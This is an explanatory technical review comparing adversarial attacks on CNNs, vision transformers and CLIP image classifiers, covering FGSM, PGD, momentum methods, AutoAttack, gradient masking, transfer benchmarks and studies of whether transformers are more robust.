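# Adversarial attacks on vision transformers and CLIP-style models, compared with attacks on CNNs

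## What an adversarial example is, and how CNNs, vision transformers and CLIP read an image

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misreads it. In images, the change is usually too faint for a person to notice. For example, a model might label a photograph of a cat as a toaster, though people still see a cat. NIST (2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces such attacks back to work by Kearns and Li in 1988, and says two groups showed in 2004 that adversarial examples exist for the linear classifiers used in spam filters. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues and Biggio and colleagues independently found an effective way to compute such inputs for neural networks. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes the alterations as "small but intentionally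 worst-case". They differ from random noise because the attacker looks for the small change that does the most damage.

The standard image model at that time was the convolutional neural network, or CNN. Vision transformers became a serious alternative in 2020, and in 2021 OpenAI published CLIP, which learns from image captions, whereas earlier models learned from a fixed list of labels.

### The attack as a maximisation

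A classifier takes an image x and returns a probability for every label it knows. Its training relies on a loss, a number that is low when the correct label y gets a high probability. The usual loss is minus the logarithm of that probability, so a model that gives the right label 90% has a loss of about 0.1, and one that gives it 1% has a loss of about 4.6. Training changes the model's weights to bring the loss down. An attacker leaves the weights alone and changes the image to push the loss up. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a review of more than a hundred attacks, write the task in this form:

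x_adv = argmax L(f(x′), y), over all images x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Here f is the classifier, L the loss and ε the perturbation budget. Most work measures the distance with the max-norm, written ℓ∞, which is the largest change to any single value in the image. A colour image of 224×224 pixels has 150,528 brightness values (three per pixel, for red, green and blue), each on a scale from 0 to 255. With ε = 4/255, a value of 120 can end up anywhere from 116 to 124, and with ε = 16/255, anywhere from 104 to 136. Attacks are powerful because they can change all 150,528 values at once, each in its own direction, and thousands of changes too small to see can add up inside the model.

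Both budgets are widely used, for different purposes. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of models that resist attack, fixed 4/255 for ImageNet, the standard collection of about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Wang and colleagues use 16/255, as is common for attacks that must carry over from one model to another. A result at one budget is a poor guide to results at the other, so each result needs to be reported with its budget.

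The max-norm is a convenient but fairly crude measure of visible change. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel would not bother a viewer, but it changes many pixel values by far more than 16 steps, so the budget forbids it. Croce and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, calling resistance to small perturbations within such a budget necessary but not sufficient.

### What the attacker knows, and what counts as success

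In a white-box attack (also called a direct attack), the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image shows whether a small increase or decrease in each brightness value would raise the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses the gradient to take one step, and projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many.

A transfer attack does not require the weights of the model it targets, called the victim model. The attacker computes the adversarial example on a surrogate model whose weights are available, then submits the finished image to the victim model. This works surprisingly often. According to NIST, several research groups have suggested that it works because separately trained models learn partly overlapping boundaries between classes. Other attacks send the victim model many queries and use the scores or labels it returns,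 but a pure transfer attack does not need these queries.

White-box access is a generous assumption about the attacker, which NIST defends because it tests a system against the worst case. Real attackers may not use gradients at all. NIST cites a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, in which Apruzzese and colleagues identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 images that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred these images, and none seemed to have used optimisation.

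An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one. An untargeted attacker therefore raises the loss for the true label, and a targeted attacker lowers the loss for the chosen label. Targeted attacks are much harder, at least when the perturbation has to transfer to other models. Wang and colleagues' benchmark, for example, gives untargeted attacks 10 gradient steps and targeted attacks 300. Most attacks compute a new perturbation for each image, but NIST also describes universal perturbations, which are single patterns that cause errors on most images they are added to.

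Researchers then report either the attack success rate or robust accuracy. The attack success rate is the share of attacked images on which the model errs or, for a targeted attack, gives the answer the attacker chose. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the model still classifies correctly under attack. For an untargeted attack, the two add up to 100% if they cover the same images, but often they don't. Suppose a model classifies 80% of clean images correctly and an attack makes it misclassify half of those. The success rate is 50% over the images it originally classified correctly, while robust accuracy is 40% over the whole test set.

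Strictly defined, robust accuracy is the share of images on which the model answers correctly for every perturbation within the budget. No one can check every perturbation, and Croce and colleagues note that computing the exact figure is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, meaning that no efficient method is known. An attack tries only some of the perturbations, so the measured figure is an upper bound on the true one. A weak attack, or one with a badly chosen step size, makes a model look more robust than it is. Claims that one architecture resists attack better than another can be wrong for this reason.

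### Convolutional networks

A CNN scans an image with small filters. Each filter is a grid of weights, for example 3×3 pixels, with a separate set of weights for each of the three colour channels. The network places the filter over one spot, multiplies each weight by the value underneath, adds up the products, then moves the filter along and repeats. The sums form a new grid, called a feature map, with large numbers wherever the filter's pattern occurs, such as an edge at a certain angle or a patch of texture.

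A CNN applies a filter with the same weights at every position, so a filter that responds to an edge in one corner responds to it in any other. Small filters also need fewer weights. In an example from *An Introduction to Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015), a 6×6 filter on a 64×64 colour image has 108 weights, while a unit connected to the entire image would have 12,288.

Later layers run filters over the feature maps of earlier ones, so their units depend on larger areas of the image. The part of the input that can affect a unit is its receptive field. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, gives an example with 2×2 filters in which a unit in the first layer depends on four input values and a unit in the second on nine. A deep CNN such as ResNet-50, with 50 layers, eventually covers the whole image, but it does so by combining neighbouring regions layer by layer. Its last layers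 pool the feature maps and turn them into one score per label.

### Vision transformers

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the transformer, a design from language processing, to images. Its vision transformer, or ViT, cuts an image into square patches and uses them in place of words. A 224×224 image has 14 × 14 = 196 patches of 16×16 pixels. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, which a learned matrix converts into a vector called the patch's token. The model adds a learned position vector to each token because nothing else marks where the patch came from. It also puts an extra token, the class token, at the front. This token doesn't represent any patch, and the model uses its final state to produce the answer.

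The 197 tokens then pass through a series of layers (12 in the Base model). In each layer, the tokens first exchange information through self-attention, then a small network processes each token separately. A model's name gives its size and patch width. ViT-B/16 is the Base model with 16-pixel patches, while ViT-B/32 uses 32-pixel patches, so it has only 49.

Self-attention comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, who built it for machine translation. Its formula is short:

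softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

Three learned matrices turn each token into a query, a key and a value, and Q, K and V are these vectors stacked into tables. The product QKᵀ contains a score for every pair of tokens, which measures how well one token's query matches the other's key. Dividing by √d, where d is the length of a key, stops the scores from growing with d. Very large scores would make the softmax's gradients nearly vanish, which hampers training. The softmax turns each token's row of scores into positive weights that add up to one, so that scores of 2, 1 and 0 become roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Each token's new content is the weighted average of all the values. A layer does this several times in parallel, in heads that each have their own learned matrices.

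An attacker who changes one patch of an image can affect every other token within the first layer of a ViT. In a CNN, the same change spreads outward one convolution at a time. How much the other tokens in a ViT change depends on the attention weights, which vary with the image and may be close to zero. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) found that in the lowest layers of trained ViTs, some heads drew on nearby patches and others on distant ones, while in the highest layers all heads drew on the whole image. In trained ResNets, the effective receptive field started small and grew gradually.

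The same study gives a reason not to credit such differences to architecture alone. Those models had trained on about 300 million images. When Raghu and colleagues looked at large ViTs trained only on ImageNet, the lower layers had not learned to attend locally. Accuracy also depends on training data. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that ViTs trained on ImageNet without strong regularisation were a few percentage points less accurate than ResNets of comparable size, but that ViTs trained on 14 million to 300 million images matched or outperformed ResNets. An off-the-shelf ViT and CNN may therefore differ as much in their training data as in their design.

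### CLIP

A conventional classifier, whether a CNN or a ViT, can choose only among the labels it was trained on, while CLIP has no fixed list of labels. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million images and their accompanying text from the internet, and trained two networks together on these pairs. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector, and the text encoder turns text into a vector of the same length.

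CLIP's training is contrastive (the C in its name) and uses batches of 32,768 image-text pairs. For each batch, the system computes the cosine similarity between every image vector and every text vector, about a billion combinations, of which only 32,768 are real pairs. The loss measures how well these similarities pick out the right text for each image and the right image for each text from everything in the batch. Lowering it pulls the vectors of real pairs together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart.

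CLIP can do zero-shot classification with no further training. To sort photographs into cats, dogs and toasters, the user writes a sentence for each label, such as "A photo of a cat.", and the text encoder turns the sentences into vectors. CLIP picks the label whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the image vector. To get probabilities, it multiplies the similarities by a learned scale factor and applies a softmax. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet this way, matching the original ResNet-50 without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training images.

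Radford and colleagues capped the scale factor at 100 to keep training stable. At that cap, a lead of 0.05 in cosine similarity makes one label about 150 times as probable as its rival, so an attacker can reverse a confident answer by turning the image vector only slightly. The attacker can also work without a list of labels, by moving the image vector away from its original position or towards the vector of a chosen sentence.

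CLIP is a training method, not an architecture, and its image encoder can be a CNN or a ViT. Radford and colleagues trained five ResNets and three vision transformers on the same image-text pairs with the same loss. Comparing a CLIP ResNet with a CLIP ViT therefore varies only the architecture, while comparing a CLIP ViT-B/16 with a ViT-B/16 trained on labels varies only the training. Comparing an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 with a CLIP ViT varies both, so any gap could come from either.

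Even the cleaner comparisons do not isolate a single difference. The CLIP ResNets end in a pooling layer that uses attention, so they are not purely convolutional, and the encoders differ in size. Switching from training on labels to training on captions also changes both the data and the loss.

### Adversarial training

Either kind of encoder can also undergo training meant to make it resist attack. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put this adversarial training as a problem with a maximum inside a minimum:

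min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attack, which searches for the most harmful perturbation δ of each training image. The outer minimum then adjusts the weights θ to minimize the average loss E on the attacked images.

Training a model to resist attacks lowers its accuracy on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the adversarially trained models in the RobustBench ranking with normally trained ones. The 30 adversarially trained ImageNet models averaged 73.12% accuracy on clean images and 46.69% under attack at 4/255. Their clean accuracy was 8.52 points lower than that of normally trained models with matching architectures.

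## Attacks on CNNs: one gradient step and many

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, is about the simplest attack that uses gradients. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image once, then moves every brightness value by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y))

The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient entry (+1 or −1), so a value with a tiny gradient moves as far as one with a large gradient. The attacker loses nothing by this under the max-norm, which limits the change to each value separately. The attack takes one forward pass and one backward pass through the network.

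### Why one step can be enough

Goodfellow and colleagues explained the method's success with an argument about linear models. If a score is a weighted sum of the inputs, w·x, a perturbation η changes it by w·η, and the largest change within the budget comes from setting η = ε · sign(w). The score then moves by εmn, where n is the number of inputs and m is the mean absolute weight. A 224×224 colour image has n = 150,528, so even at ε = 1/255, the smallest change an ordinary image file can record, the score moves by about 590m. The effects of random ±1/255 changes mostly cancel, so if all the weights have size m, they typically move the score by only about 1.5m.

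Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are nearly linear because their designers favour nearly linear components, which are easy to train. FGSM treats the loss as linear around the original image and takes the best step under that approximation. For logistic regression, a linear classifier, this gives the exact worst case. On a logistic regression model trained to distinguish handwritten 3s and 7s, FGSM with ε = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. A deeper network misclassified 89.4% of attacked digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. That budget is very large (about 64/255), but the digits are almost pure black and white, and people can still read them.

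FGSM can work even if the linear explanation for it is wrong. Many networks are piecewise linear, so the space of possible images divides into regions within which the network is exactly linear. Taken literally, the linear explanation requires an image and its FGSM version to lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they lie in different regions, and that there is significantly more non-linearity in the FGSM direction than in a random one. This rules out exact linearity between the two images, but the network may still be approximately linear there, since the slope need not change much from one region to the next. Mądry and colleagues found that for small perturbation budgets the loss is often linear enough for FGSM to land close to where a multi-step attack does.

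### From one step to many

With larger budgets, a single step can overshoot. Suppose an image has a single brightness value, the budget is ε = 1, and changing the value by δ changes the loss by δ − 2δ². The slope at δ = 0 is +1, so FGSM moves to δ = 1. This lowers the loss by 1, which is worse for the attacker than leaving the image unchanged.

Now suppose the attacker takes steps of 0.1 and recomputes the slope, 1 − 4δ, after each one. The first three steps reach δ = 0.3. The slope is now negative, so the fourth step moves δ back to 0.2, and δ then alternates between 0.2 and 0.3. After ten steps δ is 0.2 and the loss has risen by 0.12, close to the maximum of 0.125 at δ = 0.25.

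Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, applied this to images. Their method, now usually called iterated FGSM or I-FGSM, starts from the original image and repeats one update:

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(xₜ), y)))

α is the step size. Clipping keeps each pixel value within ε of the original and within the range from 0 to 255. Kurakin and colleagues used α = 1/255 and slightly more steps than it takes to reach the limit ε, for example 20 steps at ε = 16/255.

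Kurakin and colleagues compared FGSM with the iterated attack on Inception v3, a CNN from Google, using all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. FGSM halved the model's accuracy at a budget of only 2/255 but did little more damage until the budget passed 32/255. The iterated attack did more damage at every budget below 48/255. They also built a targeted version that aims for the label with the lowest predicted probability, so that a dog might be classified as an aeroplane. At 16/255, it reduced the model's accuracy to 1% on a random sample of 102 images.

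The projected gradient descent (PGD) attack of Mądry and colleagues uses almost the same update. After each step, it projects the image to the nearest point within the budget, which for the max-norm is the same as clipping. The main difference is that PGD usually starts from a random point within the budget. The attacker can also run it from many starting points and keep the most harmful result.

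The random starts also show how much the result depends on the starting point. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 starting points around individual images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes). The runs ended at very different perturbations, but with nearly the same loss. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would find much higher maxima. They acknowledged that isolated higher maxima might exist, and repeating PGD from new starting points can't rule them out.

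The number of attack steps affects how robust a model looks. One of their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks had 87.3% accuracy on clean images. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Testing with FGSM alone would have overstated its robustness by more than ten points compared with twenty-step PGD. Networks trained only with FGSM at large budgets learned to handle the narrow set of images that FGSM produces and had no resistance to PGD.

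Researchers moved from one-step to multi-step attacks while working on CNNs. Kurakin and colleagues used Inception v3 in 2016, and Mądry and colleagues used a small CNN and ResNets in 2017, three years before the vision transformer appeared.

### Gradient masking and AutoAttack

Multi-step attacks depend on useful gradients. Some models are easy to fool even though their gradients are zero, random or misleading, which is called gradient masking. Suppose a defence rounds each pixel's brightness to the nearest multiple of 32 before classifying the image. A tiny change to a pixel almost never changes the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But a slightly larger change can push many pixels over a rounding threshold and change the classification.

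In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of these completely and one partially, while staying within the budgets the defences' designers had set. When a defence included a step such as rounding, they ran the real step on the forward pass but computed the gradient as if the step had left the image unchanged. For randomised defences, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. They found no sign of masking in the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues.

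Athalye and colleagues also listed warning signs of masking: FGSM beats a multi-step attack, a transfer attack beats a white-box one, an attack with an unlimited budget fails on some images, or random search finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss. Many researchers then treated the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, objected that the list does not cover every case of masking, so a defence that passes may still depend on masking.

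Masking can also arise by accident. As a model's probability for the correct label approaches 1, the gradient of the usual loss shrinks towards zero. Multiplying all of a model's class scores by 1,000 doesn't change its decisions, but it can push that probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a CIFAR-10 model whose large scores had this effect. Its accuracy was 81.30% on clean images and 79.67% under their improved version of PGD with the usual loss. With a loss they designed to avoid the problem, the same attack reduced accuracy to 41.16%.

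They called this loss the difference of logits ratio (logits are the class scores before the softmax). In its basic form, it divides the correct label's lead over the highest-scoring wrong label by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, then negates the result. Scores of 10, 8 and 5, with the correct label first, give −(10 − 8)/(10 − 5) = −0.4. Multiplying all three scores by 1,000 still gives −0.4, because scaling doesn't change the ratio.

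Auto-PGD, Croce and Hein's version of PGD, also sets the step size automatically. It starts with a step size of 2ε. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the highest loss so far has stopped rising. After halving, it continues from the image with the highest loss.

Croce and Hein then combined four attacks into a test called AutoAttack. Two are versions of Auto-PGD, one with the usual loss and one with a targeted form of the new loss. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and no gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if the model gets it right under all four.

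Combining attacks matters because any one of them can fail badly. On one CIFAR-10 model with a clean accuracy of 79.28%, FAB failed on every image. The two versions of Auto-PGD lowered accuracy to 39.99% and 32.34%, and Square Attack lowered it to 20.44%. Square Attack is gradient-free, and Athalye and colleagues had listed such an attack doing best as a warning sign. Accuracy was 18.50% when an image counted as correct only if every attack failed on it, while the model's designers had reported 52.4%.

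Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models that don't use randomness. All but one had lower robust accuracy than their original papers reported. The gap exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for 8. The robust accuracy of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model from Mądry and colleagues dropped only from 47.04% to 44.04%.

AutoAttack became the usual test largely because it has no settings for the tester to choose, so no one can make a defence look good by tuning the attack badly. It also takes a manageable amount of computation, and the RobustBench ranking adopted it as its standard. But Croce and Hein present it as a minimum test, and a model that passes may still fail against an attack designed for that model.

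### Why more steps can hurt transfer

AutoAttack is meant for direct attacks, where the only aim is to raise the loss of the model under test. In a transfer attack, maximizing the surrogate's loss can make the attack less effective against the target model.

Kurakin and colleagues saw something similar when they printed adversarial images, photographed them with a phone and gave the photographs to the same Inception v3. At 16/255, printing and photographing undid 12.5% of the successful FGSM attacks, 40.4% of the iterated ones and 72.2% of those aimed at the least likely label. They attributed this to the subtler perturbations of iterated attacks, which the camera is more likely to destroy. In a transfer attack the model changes rather than the image, but the attack can likewise fail because it depends too closely on fine details.

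*Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) measured transfer between CNNs at 16/255 and found the same trade-off. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, ten iterated steps raised the success rate on Inception v3 itself from FGSM's 72.3% to 100%. On a related CNN, Inception v4, the rate fell from 28.2% to 22.8%, and on the 152-layer ResNet it fell from 25.3% to 16.2%. Across twelve pairings of a surrogate with a different, normally trained victim, the extra steps reduced transfer in ten and increased it in two.

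Dong and colleagues explain this as overfitting. Separately trained models have similar boundaries between classes, but each has its own small irregularities. An attacker who follows the surrogate's gradient closely for ten steps can end up in one of those irregularities, where only the surrogate misclassifies the image. Dong and colleagues compare an attack to training, with the perturbation in place of the model's weights, the surrogate in place of the training data, and the victim in place of new data. More steps then fit the perturbation better to the surrogate but make it less effective against other models.

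The size of the perturbation may also matter. FGSM moves nearly every value by the full ε. An iterated attack with ten steps of ε/10 does so only where the gradient keeps the same sign at every step. A value that goes up six times and down four ends only ε/5 from where it started. FGSM therefore changes the image more overall within the same budget.

### Momentum

Dong and colleagues proposed MI-FGSM, which adds momentum to the iterated attack. The attacker keeps a running total g of past gradients and uses its sign for each step:

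gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓL(f(xₜ), y) / ‖∇ₓL(f(xₜ), y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

The first line divides the new gradient by the sum of its absolute values, so that a step with unusually large gradients does not dominate, and adds it to the total. The decay factor μ sets how much of the old total to keep. With μ = 0 the method is plain iterated FGSM, and with μ = 1 every past gradient counts equally. Transfer was best at around μ = 1. Setting α = ε/T for T steps keeps the image within the budget.

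Momentum gives a worse result in the one-value example. With μ = 1, the total is still positive when δ reaches 0.3, so δ continues to 0.5 before turning back. After ten steps, δ is at 0.1 and the gain is only 0.08. The loss surface of a real network has many small peaks, and there momentum is useful because it can carry the attack out of a poor local maximum.

With Inception v3 as the surrogate, MI-FGSM kept the 100% success rate on the surrogate and reached 48.8% on Inception v4, compared with 22.8% for the plain iterated attack. Its transfer rate also held up as the number of steps grew from one to ten, while the plain attack's fell. Dong and colleagues found that momentum made successive perturbations point in more similar directions, and they suggest that this helps the attack escape the surrogate's irregularities. They also note that steadier directions produce a larger overall perturbation,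 which might help by itself, and their results do not separate the two effects.

A second remedy for overfitting is to attack several surrogates at once. Dong and colleagues averaged the logits of three CNNs and attacked the combination. When the attack used momentum, the resulting images fooled Inception v3, which was not among the three, 87.9% of the time, compared with 69.8% for images made with the best single surrogate. Attacks combining momentum with several surrogates won both the untargeted and the targeted attack competitions at NIPS 2017, a major machine-learning conference.

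### The common benchmark of February 2026

Dozens of variations followed, often tested on different models with different settings. Wang and colleagues reran them under common conditions. They used 1,000 ImageNet-style images, resized to 224×224, and computed the perturbations on a ResNet-50. The perturbation budget was 16/255, large enough that people might notice the changes, and the untargeted attacks took ten steps of 1.6/255. They tested the perturbations against other systems, including three more CNNs, four transformers (the standard ViT and three variants) and five defences. The table gives results for the ResNet-50 surrogate, one other CNN (VGG-16) and the standard ViT.

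| Attack | What it adds | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | one step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% |
| Iterated FGSM | ten steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% |
| MI-FGSM | momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% |
| VMI-FGSM | correction from neighbouring points | 99.6% | 70.8% | 31.9% |
| EMI-FGSM | neighbouring points along the last gradient | 100.0% | 84.7% | 25.2% |
| PGN | search for flat maxima | 98.7% | 88.7% | 50.1% |
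| MEF | search for flat maxima, using the worst nearby points | 99.3% | 95.3% | 68.4% |

The first three rows show the same pattern that Dong and colleagues found among CNNs. Taking ten steps instead of one doubled the success rate on the ResNet-50 surrogate and cut it by about a third on both VGG-16 and ViT. Adding momentum brought transfer back to slightly above FGSM's level. FGSM even succeeded more often on VGG-16 than on the surrogate.

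Success on the surrogate is almost useless for predicting transfer here. All six multi-step attacks have success rates of at least 98.7% on ResNet-50, but their rates on ViT range from 7.5% to 68.4%.

### Neighbouring points and flat maxima

The next two attacks in the table also use gradients from points near the current image. VMI-FGSM picks these points at random and uses their average gradient to correct the gradient at the current image. EMI-FGSM, from *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Enhanced Momentum* (2021), picks points along the direction of the previous step's gradient and averages their gradients. Averaging should cancel some of the surrogate's irregularities, which vary from point to point, and preserve the broader trend that other models are more likely to share.

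The best attacks in the table look for flat maxima, where the loss is high and stays high in the surrounding region. Suppose the surrogate's loss has a narrow peak of height 5 and a broad hill of height 4, and the victim's loss has the same shape but is shifted slightly to one side. An image at the top of the surrogate's peak may miss the victim's peak entirely, while an image at the top of the surrogate's hill will still have a loss close to 4 on the victim. The hill is therefore the better choice for an attacker relying on transfer, although the peak would be better for one with the victim's weights.

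This reasoning assumes that moving to a neighbouring image can substitute for moving to another model. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (2023), which introduced PGN, adopts this assumption by analogy with training, where researchers have linked flat minima to better performance on new data. PGN penalises large gradients near the image, since the loss is nearly flat where gradients are small. Adding such a penalty to iterated FGSM or MI-FGSM significantly improved their transfer.

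At each step of MEF, from *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* (2024), the attacker samples random points near the current image and searches around each for a place where the loss is low. The attacker then updates the image with momentum to raise the loss at those places. If the loss is high even there, it is both high and flat across the region. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, MEF had the best average among the gradient-based attacks. It reached 68.4% on ViT and 88.3% on Swin, another transformer, using only gradients from a CNN and without the changes to a transformer's own gradients that some other attacks make.

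Attacks that aim for flatness do not always transfer well. Two other attacks with that aim, RAP and GNP, reached only 23.8% and 16.9% on ViT, below the simpler VMI-FGSM. One difficulty, according to *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025), is that the loss in the region must be high as well as flat. An attack that settles on a wide plateau of moderate loss may be too weak to fool any model.

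The attacks in the table also use different amounts of computation. All the multi-step attacks take ten steps, but iterated FGSM computes one gradient per step, while attacks that sample neighbouring points compute several. Wang and colleagues note that many recent attacks gain their strength this way, and they ask researchers to report how much computation they use. The extra computation probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since giving iterated FGSM more steps tends to make it transfer worse.

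Some newer attacks did worse than older ones. AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM reached only 13.2% and 15.1% on ViT, less than half the rate of the older VMI-FGSM. Wang and colleagues attribute such cases to unfair comparisons with earlier attacks.

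## Whether vision transformers resist direct attacks better than CNNs

In 2021, soon after the vision transformer appeared, several groups tested whether it resists white-box attacks better than a CNN. Their answers ranged from a clear yes to a clear no, although they mostly used ImageNet photographs and the same attacks (PGD and AutoAttack). They agree that without adversarial training, neither kind of model withstands attacks at the standard perturbation budget of 4/255, but they disagree about smaller budgets and about adversarially trained models.

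### Large gaps at very small budgets

*On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (Shao, Shi and colleagues, 2021) makes the strongest case for transformers. The researchers attacked publicly available ImageNet models on 1,000 test images each. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack for two ViTs and two CNNs. ResNeXt-50 is a variant of ResNet-50 with about the same number of weights.

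| ε (scale 0 to 1) | ε in brightness steps | ViT-S/16 | ViT-B/16 | ResNeXt-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no attack | 0 | 77.6% | 75.7% | 77.6% | 71.6% |
| 0.001 | 0.26 | 48.1% | 39.8% | 13.2% | 16.7% |
| 0.003 | 0.77 | 6.0% | 5.4% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 0.005 | 1.28 | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.01 | 2.55 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

ViT-S/16 leads ResNeXt-50 by 35 points in the 0.001 row, by 6 points in the next, and by half a point in the one after that. The 35-point lead depends on a budget of about a quarter of one brightness step. An ordinary image file stores only whole steps, so saving the attacked image would round every value back to the original, removing the attack. The result measures how sensitive each model is to tiny changes in an image, but an attacker who has to submit a file could not exploit the difference.

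Which model is more robust can also depend on the attack. Under 40 steps of PGD at ε = 0.001, Swin-S, a transformer that restricts self-attention to local windows, had 40.0% accuracy and ResNeXt-50 had 28.2%. Under AutoAttack, Swin-S had 7.9% and ResNeXt-50 had 13.2%.

Since any attack gives only an upper bound on robustness, Shao and colleagues also computed a lower bound with randomised smoothing. This method adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to an image many times and takes the class the model chooses most often. If that class has probability p_A and the runner-up has p_B, then with high confidence no perturbation shorter than R can change the answer:

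R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Length here means the ℓ2 norm (the square root of the sum of squared changes), and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is about 0.32. At a radius of 0.5, Shao and colleagues certified 39.7% of images for ViT-S/16 and 26.8% for ResNet-50.

A weak attack can't explain the gap in these guarantees, but the method puts a denoising network in front of the classifier, and Shao and colleagues found this network harder to train for ResNets. With noise and the denoiser but no attack, ViT-S/16 classified 64.8% of images correctly and the ResNets about 47.8%. Much of the certified gap may therefore reflect how accurately each model classifies denoised images.

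### Mixed results at one brightness step

Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges (2021), in *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks*, also concluded that transformers are more robust. They ran a wider range of attacks on seven transformers and three CNNs, using 1,000 images that every model had classified correctly. Their detailed results are more mixed than their conclusion. Under PGD at 1/255, the small ViT-S/16 did best, but ResNet-50 and ResNeXt-50 did about as well as the large ViT-L/16 and better than ViT-B/16. At 4/255, every model misclassified at least 98.4% of the images, and ResNeXt-50 and ResNet-50 had the two lowest error rates.

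In most of their other tests a transformer came first, but it wasn't always the same one. ViT-L/16 came first under one attack, and a hybrid that processes small neighbourhoods before applying global attention came first under another. The comparison included seven transformers and only three CNNs, so a transformer would often come first even if the two families were equally robust on average.

Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, controlled for the amount of training data, which the other two studies had not done. They compared ViTs and ResNets trained on the same dataset, which was ImageNet (1.3 million images), ImageNet-21k (12.8 million) or Google's JFT-300M (about 300 million). All models then received final training on ImageNet. The attack was PGD with a budget of 1/255, applied in eight steps, each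 an eighth of that size. Each cell in the table gives accuracy under attack, with the ViT first and the ResNet second.

| Pair | ImageNet | ImageNet-21k | JFT-300M |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 and ResNet-101x1 | 14.3% / 2.0% | 10.3% / 10.5% | 5.4% / 8.1% |
| ViT-B/32 and ResNet-50x3 | 17.2% / 4.8% | 15.9% / 13.0% | 9.5% / 13.4% |
| ViT-L/16 and ResNet-101x3 | 13.0% / 7.3% | 16.2% / 14.4% | 19.7% / 19.5% |
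| ViT-L/32 and ResNet-152x4 | 16.0% / 10.5% | 24.7% / 13.9% | 17.6% / 17.9% |

With ImageNet alone, the ViT does better in all four pairs. With JFT-300M, the two smaller ViTs do worse and the two larger ones tie, since a difference of a few tenths of a point is too small to count on 1,000 images. The paired models differ in size (ViT-B has 86 million weights and ResNet-101x1 has 45 million, while ResNet-152x4 has three times as many as ViT-L). But the sizes stay the same across each row, so they can't explain the change from left to right.

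More training data had the opposite effect on ordinary image damage. On ImageNet-C, a test set of photographs with added noise, blur, fog and similar corruptions, ViT-B/16 led ResNet-101x1 by 2 points after training on ImageNet and by almost 9 after training on JFT-300M. Bhojanapalli and colleagues conclude that ViTs trained on enough data are at least as robust as ResNets across a broad range of perturbations, but this conclusion fits the corruption results much better than the PGD results.

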